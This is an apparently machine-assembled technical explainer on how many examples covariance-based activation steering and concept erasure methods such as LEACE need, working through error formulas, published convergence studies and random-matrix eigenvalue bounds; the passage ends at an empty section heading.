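# How many examples covariance-based steering and concept erasure need

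## What do covariance-based steering and erasure compute from data?

Steering and concept erasure change how a language model behaves by editing its internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Steering pushes the model toward or away from a concept, such as refusing a request or using a positive tone. Erasure removes a concept, such as the gender of the person in a biography, from the internal state so that later computation cannot easily use it. Many methods for both have a closed form, so they need no training loop. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, computes averages over them, and puts the averages into a formula. The formula is exact when the averages are exact. In practice, researchers estimate the averages from a few hundred to a few million vectors with thousands of coordinates, and errors in the averages carry over into the edit.

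### Activations and their statistics

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of $d$ numbers, called its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) run labelled texts, such as positive and negative Yelp reviews, through this model and keep the last token's activation after a layer a little under halfway up the stack.

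The activation $x$ is a vector with $d$ dimensions, and the label $z$ is 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. The dataset has $n$ examples, and a share $p$ of them have $z=1$. The ratio $d/n$, the number of dimensions per example, determines the size of most estimation errors in this field.

The mean of all activations is $\mu$. The means with and without the concept are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the mean difference.

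The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d$ by $d$ table. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$, so the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. The variance along any unit direction $w$ is $w^\top\Sigma w$. The sample covariance is the same table computed from $n$ examples. The variance of activations differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker find an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Whether a distance of 5 between two activations is large therefore depends on the covariance.

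If one measures deviations from each class's own mean instead of from $\mu$, the result is the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$. The two matrices differ by a single term, for which *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) has a short proof:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

The cross-covariance is the table of how activation coordinates vary with the label. For a two-valued label it has one column, and that column is the mean difference times a constant:

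$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=E[xz]-E[x]E[z]=p(\mu_1-\mu)=p(1-p)\,\delta .$$

The research group EleutherAI proves this in a blog post on erasure with known labels and shows that it also holds column by column for concepts with more than two values.

Whitening multiplies centred activations by $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the covariance. The whitened activations have variance one in every direction, and no two coordinates correlate. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the pseudoinverse $\Sigma^+$ replaces the inverse and inverts $\Sigma$ only in directions where the data vary.

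A projection is a linear map that changes nothing when one applies it a second time. For example, a projection can map each point of an object to its shadow on a flat surface. Any two points on the same light ray cast the same shadow, so the projection deletes the direction of the rays, which is called the kernel. The surface is the range. The projection is orthogonal if the rays meet the surface at a right angle and oblique otherwise. Tilting the surface without moving the rays changes the range but not the kernel.

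### Edits that need only means

The simplest steering edit adds a multiple of the mean difference to each activation:

$$x' = x+\alpha\delta ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Sadeghi and Becker note that contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses this vector up to scale, and so does work on the "refusal direction", along which a chat model's refusals can be steered.

EleutherAI argues for steering along $\delta$ in a post on the difference in means. Suppose later parts of the model read the concept through a linear score $\beta^\top x+c$, where $\beta$ is unknown but the score predicts the label better than a constant guess. Then $\beta^\top\delta$ must be positive, because otherwise the score would on average be no higher with the concept than without it, and a constant would do at least as well. Adding a positive multiple of $\delta$ therefore raises every such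 score. Any other direction has a component perpendicular to $\delta$, and for some possible $\beta$ that component is harmful enough that the push lowers the score. In this worst-case sense, $\delta$ is the best direction to add. EleutherAI offers the theorem as an explanation for Sam Marks and Max Tegmark's success in steering transformers this way. The theorem assumes that the model reads the concept linearly and that $\delta$ is the true difference in means.

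Mean projection deletes the mean difference instead of adding it:

$$x' = x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\delta}.$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies from the overall mean along $\delta$, and the edit subtracts that component. The two class means are then equal. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) uses the cross-covariance and gives the same projection when the concept has two values.

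### The covariance-adjusted direction

Neither edit accounts for how much activations vary in different directions, which matters a good deal for reading a concept. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have $\delta=(1,1)$ and within-class variances of 1 and 100. A score along $\delta$ weights both coordinates equally and so includes all the noise of the second. The squared gap between the class means is then only 0.04 times the variance of the score. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's variance, which gives $w=(1,\,0.01)$, raises this ratio to 1.01.

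The general form is the covariance-adjusted direction, which statisticians know as Fisher's discriminant:

$$w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta .$$

No other direction has a higher ratio of between-class to within-class variance. It does not matter whether one inverts $\Sigma_W$ or $\Sigma$. The matrices differ only by a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$, and a standard identity (Sherman–Morrison) then gives

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\frac{\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta}{1+p(1-p)\,\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta},$$

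which is the same direction at a different length.

One can steer with $w$ instead of $\delta$, but they are different vectors. Multiplying $w$ by the covariance gives $\delta$, up to scale. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why a good direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering it. Computing $w$ requires inverting the covariance, but with fewer examples than dimensions the sample covariance is singular and has no inverse. They therefore first add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which is a form of shrinkage. As $\lambda$ grows, the covariance affects $w$ less, and in the limit $w$ points in the direction of $\delta$.

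### LEACE and the guardedness theorem

An eraser is an affine map $x\mapsto Px+b$ on activations, fitted so that linear classifiers can't detect a concept in the result. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the eraser that changes activations least on average.

"Unreadable" here means linear guardedness, the condition that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy or squared error. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to equal class means, which is equivalent to zero cross-covariance.

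Suppose first that all class means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a predictor's outputs on each class with their average cannot increase a convex loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its output at the class mean, which is the same for every class, so some constant guess does at least as well as the predictor. Conversely, suppose that a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. Because it minimizes the loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero there. That gradient is the negative of the cross-covariance, so the cross-covariance is also zero, and by the formula above the class means are equal. The proof assumes only that the means are finite, so the activations need not be Gaussian.

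Even when guardedness holds exactly, information about the concept can remain. LEACE matches the class means, but the classes can still differ in covariance, and *MANCE* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe can recover the concept from that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance, because ranking quality is not a convex loss.

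The theorem turns erasure into a condition on the matrix $P$. Covariance is linear, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Px+b,\,z)=P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=p(1-p)\,P\delta ,$$

and an affine edit erases a two-valued concept if and only if $P\delta=0$. Many matrices satisfy this, mean projection among them. LEACE picks the one with the smallest average squared change, in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten: $W(x-\mu)$.
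2. In whitened coordinates the mean difference is $W\delta$. Take the component along it by orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening of that component and subtract it from the original activation.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the orthogonal projection onto $W\delta$ and $W^+$ for the map that undoes the whitening,

$$r(x)=x-W^+\,\Pi\,W(x-\mu).$$

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix, the whitening does nothing and LEACE reduces to mean projection. The same formula removes more directions for concepts with more values. For example, LEACE removes 17 directions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags.

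### What each estimate controls

For a two-valued concept the three steps collapse into something simpler. Written out, the formula becomes

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,q^\top(x-\mu),\qquad q=\frac{\Sigma^+\delta}{\delta^\top\Sigma^+\delta}.$$

Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, derive this form. Its matrix is $I-\delta q^\top$, the identity minus a rank-one matrix. The edit moves any activation along $\delta$, and $q$ determines how far. Since $q$ is a rescaled version of the covariance-adjusted direction $\Sigma^+\delta$, LEACE in effect measures the concept along that direction and subtracts along $\delta$. Mean projection has the same form with $q=\delta/(\delta^\top\delta)$.

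By construction $q^\top\delta=1$, and erasure needs nothing more:

$$(I-\delta q^\top)\delta=\delta-\delta\,(q^\top\delta)=0 .$$

This holds for any $q$ with $q^\top\delta=1$, however inaccurate the covariance estimate used to compute it. The map deletes only multiples of $\delta$, because if $(I-\delta q^\top)y=0$, then $y=\delta(q^\top y)$. Aimoldin and colleagues show that the result still holds when the sample covariance is singular, because the sample's mean difference always lies in the part of the space where the sample varies. The mean difference sets the direction that the map deletes, like the direction of the light in the shadow picture, and the covariance affects only the tilt of the surface onto which the map projects.

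The tilt affects the average squared change, which is $\|\delta\|^2\,q^\top\Sigma q$, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance. LEACE's $q$ minimizes this change. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the reduction with four points. The first coordinate and the label are independent, and each is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance. The second coordinate is their sum. The class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so $\delta=(0,2)$, and the covariance matrix has rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The first two rows of the table below are their example, and the third uses the same formula with a covariance that has the wrong sign.

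| Covariance in the formula | $q$ | Average squared change | Gap between class means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance (LEACE) | $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Identity (mean projection) | $(0,\ 0.5)$ | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation with the wrong sign | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 5 | 0 |

A covariance that is wrong in this way makes the edit five times as large, but the edit still removes the concept. If the covariance is correct but the mean difference is tilted slightly, from $(0,2)$ to $(0.2,2)$, the edit leaves the class means about 0.29 apart, compared with 2 before. No choice of $q$ brings that gap to zero, because the edit can only move activations along the tilted direction.

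Errors in the estimated mean difference leave residual concept signal, which a linear classifier can still learn from new data, while errors in the estimated covariance cause collateral distortion, meaning change beyond what the removal requires. A wrong mean difference also adds some distortion. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a strong version of this separation. If two projections delete the same direction, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions on either output, because an invertible linear map connects the two outputs. The paper also confirms this empirically on embeddings. The equivalence breaks if the classifier is regularised or not refitted. The later layers of a frozen language model are not refitted, so the distortion can change what the model does.

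Steering along the covariance-adjusted direction has no such separation, because it adds the vector $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ itself. An error in the covariance therefore changes the steering direction.

An eraser needs the covariance at all only because it has to work without labels. When the label is available at the moment of the edit, EleutherAI shows that the least-squares eraser is

$$x'=x-(z-p)\,\delta ,$$

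with no covariance in it. LEACE's $q^\top(x-\mu)$ is a stand-in for $z-p$: it averages $1-p$ over examples with the concept and $-p$ over examples without it, exactly as $z-p$ does. The version with labels has a drawback. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on its output often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data, because the edit itself depends on the label.

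### How many numbers each method estimates

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries. At $d=4{,}096$ that is 8,390,656.

| Edit | Estimated quantities | Numbers at $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the mean difference | $\delta$ | 4,096 |
| Mean projection | $\delta,\ \mu$ | 8,192 |
| Covariance-adjusted direction | $\delta,\ \Sigma_W$ | 8,394,752 |
| LEACE, two-valued concept | $\delta,\ \mu,\ \Sigma$ | 8,398,848 |

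Aimoldin and colleagues report that mean projection needs memory of order $d$, while LEACE needs memory of order $d^2$ and a further $d^3$ operations for whitening.

The count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because each example supplies $d$ numbers. A two-valued LEACE edit also depends on the 8.39 million covariance entries only through the $d$ numbers in $q$. Still, a sample covariance at this width has no inverse with fewer than 4,097 examples. Sample sizes in practice fall on both sides of that threshold. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on $2^{22}$ tokens (about 4.2 million), so $d/n$ would be roughly 0.001 at this width. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,000 Yelp reviews and kept some for evaluation, so their $d/n$ for Llama was above 2.

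### The theorem covers the sample

The guardedness theorem holds for whatever distribution supplies the means and covariances. If someone fits LEACE on $n$ examples, that distribution is the sample itself, so the class means agree exactly on those examples after erasure. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe fitted to optimality on the same data must output a constant, which gives it a ranking score of exactly 0.5, or chance. This score is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence about leakage on other data. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, likewise treat zero covariance in a sample as a weaker condition than the failure of every linear classifier on the population.

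Held-out data, meaning examples that nobody used to fit the edit, have their own class means. Let $\hat\delta$ be the mean difference in the fitting sample and $\hat M$ the matrix of the fitted eraser. The fit guarantees $\hat M\hat\delta=0$. For the true mean difference this leaves

$$\hat M\delta=-\hat M(\hat\delta-\delta).$$

The gap that remains between the classes in the population is the estimation error of the mean difference, passed through the eraser.

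## How many examples does a difference of means need?

An error in the estimated mean difference affects steering even more directly than erasure, because adding the estimated vector to an activation also adds its error. The size of the error depends on the activations' total variance and the number of examples in each class, and whether it matters depends on the length of the true mean difference.

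### The expected squared error

Suppose there are $n_1$ examples with the concept and $n_0$ without it, all independent and with finite variance. They need not be Gaussian. The error in the first class mean is an average of deviations:

$$\hat\mu_1-\mu_1=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}(x_i-\mu_1).$$

The squared length of this vector is a sum of dot products between pairs of deviations, divided by $n_1^2$. Deviations of two different examples are independent, so their dot product averages to zero. What remains is the $n_1$ products of a deviation with itself. Each averages to the trace of the covariance, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, so the expected squared error is the trace divided by $n_1$. The errors of the two class means are independent and add up. If both classes have covariance $\Sigma_W$, then

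$$E\|\hat\delta-\delta\|^2=T\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right),\qquad T=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W .$$

With classes of equal size, the bracket is $4/n$. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's average variance of 0.01 over Llama's 4,096 coordinates gives a total variance $T$ of about 41. With 100 examples per class, the expected squared error is 0.82, so the error vector is about 0.9 long. With 1,000 per class, its length is about 0.29.

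The smaller class limits the accuracy. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples, while random images for comparison take almost no effort to collect. With 50 of each, the squared error is $0.04\,T$. Adding unlimited random images would only halve it, to $0.02\,T$.

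Wenkmann and Garreau also tested the $1/n$ rate on real activations. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew $n_0$ random examples, with $n_0$ between 10 and 300, computed 50 vectors at each size and summed the variances of their coordinates. The total fell roughly as $1/n_0$ in image, tabular, text and image-text models, including the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The choice of layer changed the constant but not the rate, as expected if $T$ differs between layers. Because the concept examples were fixed, this measure leaves out the error in the concept mean. In a separate experiment they varied the number of concept examples, and the vectors again became more stable as that number grew.

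### The angle to the true direction

People who steer usually choose the strength separately, so they care more about the direction of $\hat\delta$ than about its length. The squared cosine between the estimated and the true mean difference is

$$\cos^2=\frac{(\delta^\top\hat\delta)^2}{\|\delta\|^2\,\|\hat\delta\|^2}.$$

If the error spreads over many directions, only a small part of it lies along $\delta$, and $\delta^\top\hat\delta$ is close to $\|\delta\|^2$. The squared length of $\hat\delta$ is on average $\|\delta\|^2$ plus the expected squared error. Substituting both gives

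$$\cos^2\approx\frac{1}{1+R\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)},\qquad R=\frac{T}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

$R$ is the total variance divided by the squared signal. The approximation needs a high effective rank $r$. For roughly Gaussian errors, the typical deviation of a single sample's squared error from its expectation is at most a fraction $\sqrt{2/r}$ of that expectation. This bound is 20% at $r=50$ but 100% at $r=2$, where the error in one sample may be much smaller or larger than the formula predicts.

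If the mean difference in the Llama example has length 2, then $R$ is about 10. The expected cosine is 0.91 with 100 examples per class and 0.99 with 1,000. Solving for $n$ with equal classes gives $n=4R\cos^2/(1-\cos^2)$:

| $R$ | $n$ for cosine 0.90 | $n$ for cosine 0.95 | $n$ for cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 37 | 197 |
| 10 | 171 | 370 | 1,970 |
| 100 | 1,705 | 3,703 | 19,701 |

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. If one model spreads the same total variance over 8,192 coordinates instead of 4,096, and $\delta$ has the same length, the mean difference needs the same number of examples. More dimensions raise the requirement only if they bring in variance without lengthening $\delta$ to match. With an average variance $v$ per coordinate, $T=dv$, and the error term for equal classes becomes

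$$\frac{4R}{n}=4\cdot\frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

The effect of $d/n$ on the accuracy of a difference of means depends on how large the noise per coordinate is relative to the signal. When that noise is small enough, the estimate can be accurate even with far fewer examples than dimensions.

The scale of the activations doesn't matter either, because multiplying every activation by a constant multiplies $T$ and $\|\delta\|^2$ by the same factor. The variance per coordinate in Gemma is several hundred thousand times that in Llama, but that difference alone doesn't show which model needs more examples.

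### Paired examples

Many steering datasets come in pairs. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), for instance, each concept has 100 sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$. With $m$ independent pairs, the estimate is the average of the $\Delta_i$, and the same derivation gives

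$$E\|\hat\delta-\delta\|^2=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\Delta}{m},$$

where $\Sigma_\Delta$ is the covariance of the differences. Whatever the two sentences have in common, such as the chef, cancels in the subtraction. If a share $\rho$ of the total variance is common to both members of a pair, then $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\Delta=2(1-\rho)T$. At $\rho=0.9$, one needs a tenth as many pairs as with unrelated sentences.

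The gain comes from how the examples were written. Shuffling the partners afterwards produces exactly the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. But shuffling gives a wrong estimate of the error, because the shuffled differences contain variance that cancelled in the original pairs. For paired data, $R$ below means $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\Delta/\|\delta\|^2$, and the squared cosine is approximately $1/(1+R/m)$.

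### Braun's convergence study

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly real steering vectors converge as examples are added. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One dataset tests whether the model prefers ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. The two prompts in each pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer token at the end. Braun recorded the activation at that token in layer 13.

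For each behaviour, Braun averaged the differences from 500 pairs to get a reference vector. Braun then computed vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 trials at each size. For most behaviours, the mean cosine similarity to the reference vector was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of the datasets and used 250 in the later experiments.

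These cosines overstate the accuracy, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. The reference has a sampling error of its own, and every subset shares part of it. The covariance between the error of a subset mean and the error of the full mean is $\Sigma_\Delta/500$, so the dot product of the two vectors is on average $\|\delta\|^2(1+R/500)$. Dividing by their lengths gives

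$$\cos(\text{subset},\text{reference})\approx\sqrt{\frac{1+R/500}{1+R/m}},\qquad \cos(\text{subset},\text{truth})\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+R/m}} .$$

The subset's cosine with the true direction is therefore its measured cosine with the reference times the reference's own cosine with the true direction. A measured 0.95 at 150 pairs implies $R\approx24$, so the reference has a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction and the subset has 0.93. Likewise, a measured 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87. The correction is modest, and it assumes that the 500 pairs are independent draws. Repeated phrasing in a dataset can violate that assumption.

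Braun also divided the length of each individual difference by the length of the steering vector, which gives a rough check on these values of $R$. This ratio averaged around 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. The mean squared length of an individual difference is $\|\delta\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\Delta$, so a ratio of 2 means $R\approx3$, a ratio of 4 means $R\approx15$, and $R=24$ corresponds to a ratio of about 5. At $R=15$ the formula predicts a cosine of 0.97 with the reference at 150 pairs, which fits Braun's finding that most behaviours passed 0.95. This is not a proper test of the formula, because Braun did not fit it to the curves and the comparison is between two summaries of the same data.

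With these values one can estimate the cosine with the true direction at other sample sizes:

| Pairs | $R=3$ | $R=15$ | $R=24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. By the estimate above, that is plenty for a behaviour with consistent differences, but it leaves an error of about 35 degrees for one with $R=24$.

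### Agreement between examples

Braun repeated the experiment with 10 to 100 pairs and found that the behaviours that steered well also converged faster. They converged faster because their individual differences point in similar directions, which is what a small $R$ means. Setting $m=1$ in the cosine formula shows that a single difference typically has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true mean at $R=3$ and 0.25 at $R=15$.

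The same agreement predicted how well steering worked on 500 separate test questions. For behaviours whose individual differences had a higher average cosine with the steering vector, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions, where backfiring means making the target answer less likely. Steering backfired on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions for the six behaviours that steered best, depending on the prompt format Braun used to build the vector, and on about half for the worst six.

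Sampling error is too small to explain why some behaviours steer badly. Braun built these vectors from 250 pairs, where even $R=24$ gives a cosine of about 0.96 with the true mean difference, so a perfect estimate would hardly change the edit. For the behaviours that steer badly, the true mean difference itself poorly describes what separates the two answers on any particular question. Braun similarly concludes that a single constant shift is too simple for them.

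### More data and stronger steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured behaviour instead of cosines. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 traits and personas, normally with 200 examples for each. In one experiment they varied the number of examples, tried steering strengths from 1 to 10, and used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly each answer showed the trait. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths. With larger datasets, steering kept improving as the strength rose, and quality did not collapse until higher strengths. Bas and Novak conclude that 10 examples are enough to capture the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise enough to allow stronger steering.

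The error formula predicts something like this, because steering with strength $\alpha$ adds both the intended $\alpha\delta$ and an error with a typical length of $\alpha\sqrt{4T/n}$. At $R=10$, the error is twice as long as $\alpha\delta$ with 10 examples and 0.63 times as long with 100. Increasing $\alpha$ enlarges both, so a noisy vector becomes damaging at a lower strength. The estimate also casts doubt on the claim that 10 examples capture the direction, because at $R=10$ they would give a cosine with $\delta$ of only about 0.45. The claim could well be true for a trait with a much smaller $R$.

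The best strength may also have shifted because a vector from few examples is longer on average. Its expected squared length is $\|\delta\|^2(1+4R/n)$, so at $R=10$ it is about 2.2 times too long with 10 examples and 1.2 times too long with 100. Bas and Novak report that the raw activation differences shrank as the sample grew, and they do not mention rescaling the vectors to a common length. If they did not rescale them, the same nominal strength changed the activations more with the small-sample vectors, which would lower the best strength even without any error in direction. They plot the result for only one persona, "Vegan", so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular sample size.

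### Confounded contrasts

Sampling error is the distance between the estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited examples of the same kind, and that value can itself be wrong. If examples with the concept also differ from the others in some unrelated way, the estimate converges to $\delta+b$, where $b$ is the average shift that the unrelated difference causes. When $b$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, the squared cosine becomes

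$$\cos^2\approx\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2+\|b\|^2+T\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)} .$$

Adding examples shrinks only the last term. If $b$ is as long as $\delta$, the cosine cannot exceed 0.71. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise note that a larger concept set reduces sampling variability but can still represent the concept badly.

A vector can converge quickly to a direction that is not purely that of the behaviour. Braun also built vectors from prompts that begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, without an answer token at the end. For most behaviours, the vector from 10 such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference, which implies an $R$ of about 1. The instruction is the same kind of text in every pair, so the differences point in similar directions. But vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt formats had cosines between 0.07 and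 0.86, so at most one format can give the pure direction of the behaviour. Vectors from the instruction prompts also did not steer more reliably than the others.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, measured how large an unwanted component can be. In three open models, they built one vector for Kantian ethics and one for utilitarianism. Each was the average difference between activations under an instruction to apply that framework and activations under a neutral instruction. The two instructions differ both in whether the model should apply any ethical framework and in which one it should apply. The framework-specific part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the vector and the framework-specific direction was about a quarter. On held-out dilemmas, either vector moved the scores for both frameworks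 by nearly the same amount, while a written instruction raised one score and lowered the other.

A better contrast removes part of the problem but does not guarantee that adding a vector will control the concept. Subtracting the utilitarian vector from the Kantian one cancels what they share, but Xu and Sun found that steering along the remaining axis at the vectors' own scale was only about a tenth as selective as a written instruction.

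Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case where the label and the confound coincide almost completely. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it answered "entailment" nearly every time. To repair its reasoning, they computed a steering vector as the mean activation on items the model got right minus the mean on items it got wrong. But the right items were almost all entailments and the wrong items almost all contradictions, so the vector captured the answer label. When they applied it to rules the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. Adding the vector only at the final label token changed the answers, while adding it only during the written reasoning had no effect.

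The size of the collapse depends on the steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength avoids it, but their sweep shows perfect accuracy on the benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and a sharp drop only at 1.5, the strength they used. Correctness is still confounded with the label, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Separating the two requires contradictions that the model classified correctly, and it got none of the benchmark's 4,957 contradictions right.

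A common control is to shuffle the labels and recompute the vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average steering gain of 0.124 for real vectors and close to zero for shuffled ones. This shows that the effect is not noise, but it cannot detect a confound, because shuffling removes $b$ along with $\delta$. The control can also mislead when the shuffled vector itself steers the model. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, a vector from shuffled labels still flipped every answer, which they attribute to the confound. Another reason may be that a shuffled mean difference consists of sampling error, which is largest in the directions where activations vary most. In the late layer they steered, the answer label is plausibly such a direction. Scaling the vector to a fixed length then makes even a tiny error steer at full strength.

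Some errors look like confounds but would shrink with more data of the right kind. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion directions for the speech model Moshi from 800 clips per emotion, recorded by only ten speakers. Directions for "angry" from two separate groups of five speakers had a cosine of 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". Kuli estimates that about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions was due to the speakers they had in common. Adding more speakers would average out that part of the error, but adding more clips from the same ten would not.

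## Why does a sample covariance matrix go wrong in thousands of dimensions?

A covariance matrix is harder to estimate than a mean difference. For Gaussian data, the estimated variance along any one direction chosen in advance has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or about 2% with 4,096 examples. But LEACE and the covariance-adjusted direction invert the whole matrix, and the inverse depends most on the directions in which the sample varies least. Among thousands of directions, some will have a sample variance far below their true variance.

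### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the activations do not correlate. The variances along these directions are its eigenvalues. In the simplest case the coordinates are independent with variance 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance still average about 1, but they spread out. When $d$ and $n$ are both large and $n$ is at least $d$, they fill the interval from

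$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\quad\text{to}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices* (Marcenko and Pastur, 1967) derives it for a sum of $n$ projections onto random directions, each multiplied by a constant $\tau$. The edges of the eigenvalue distribution are $\tau(1\pm\sqrt{c})^2$, with $c=n/d$. An activation $x$ with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1 has a squared length close to $d$, so $xx^\top$ is roughly $d$ times a projection. Averaging $n$ of these matrices gives $\tau=d/n$, which turns the paper's edges into the ones above. Independent coordinates with equal variance and a finite fourth moment are enough, so the data need not be Gaussian.

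For Gaussian data, $\sqrt{d/n}$ follows from a short calculation. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries has a mean of 1 and a variance of $2/n$. Each of the $d(d-1)$ other entries should be 0 but has a variance of $1/n$. Adding the expected squares and dividing by $d$ gives an average squared eigenvalue of $1+(d+1)/n$. Since the average eigenvalue is 1, the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. At $n=2d$, the typical error of an off-diagonal entry is only 0.011, but nearly 17 million such errors together give the eigenvalues a standard deviation of about 0.7.

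For $d=4{,}096$ the law gives:

| Examples $n$ | $d/n$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 ($d$) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 8,192 ($2d$) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 40,960 ($10d$) | 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 409,600 ($100d$) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Even with 100 examples per dimension, the extreme eigenvalues are off by about 20%. Bringing all the eigenvalues within 10% of the truth takes about $420d$ examples, or 1.7 million. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on 4.2 million tokens. If those tokens were independent, the eigenvalues at this width would range from 0.94 to 1.06, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent.

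Real activations have very unequal eigenvalues. Abi Younes, Ding and Trogdon (2025), in *A Lanczos-Based Algorithmic Approach for Spike Detection in Large Sample Covariance Matrices*, note that the sample eigenvalues then follow a "deformed" version of the law, which depends on the true spectrum. The simple version still describes relative errors, however. Suppose $x=\Sigma^{1/2}z$, where $z$ has independent coordinates of variance 1, and let $\hat\Sigma$ and $\hat\Sigma_z$ be the sample covariances of $x$ and $z$. Then $\hat\Sigma=\Sigma^{1/2}\hat\Sigma_z\Sigma^{1/2}$, and for any direction $w$

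$$\frac{w^\top\hat\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}=\frac{u^\top\hat\Sigma_z u}{u^\top u},\qquad u=\Sigma^{1/2}w .$$

The ratio of sample variance to true variance therefore ranges over the interval in the table, whatever the true covariance is. At $n=2d$, the sample always understates the variance along some direction by a factor of nearly 12.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

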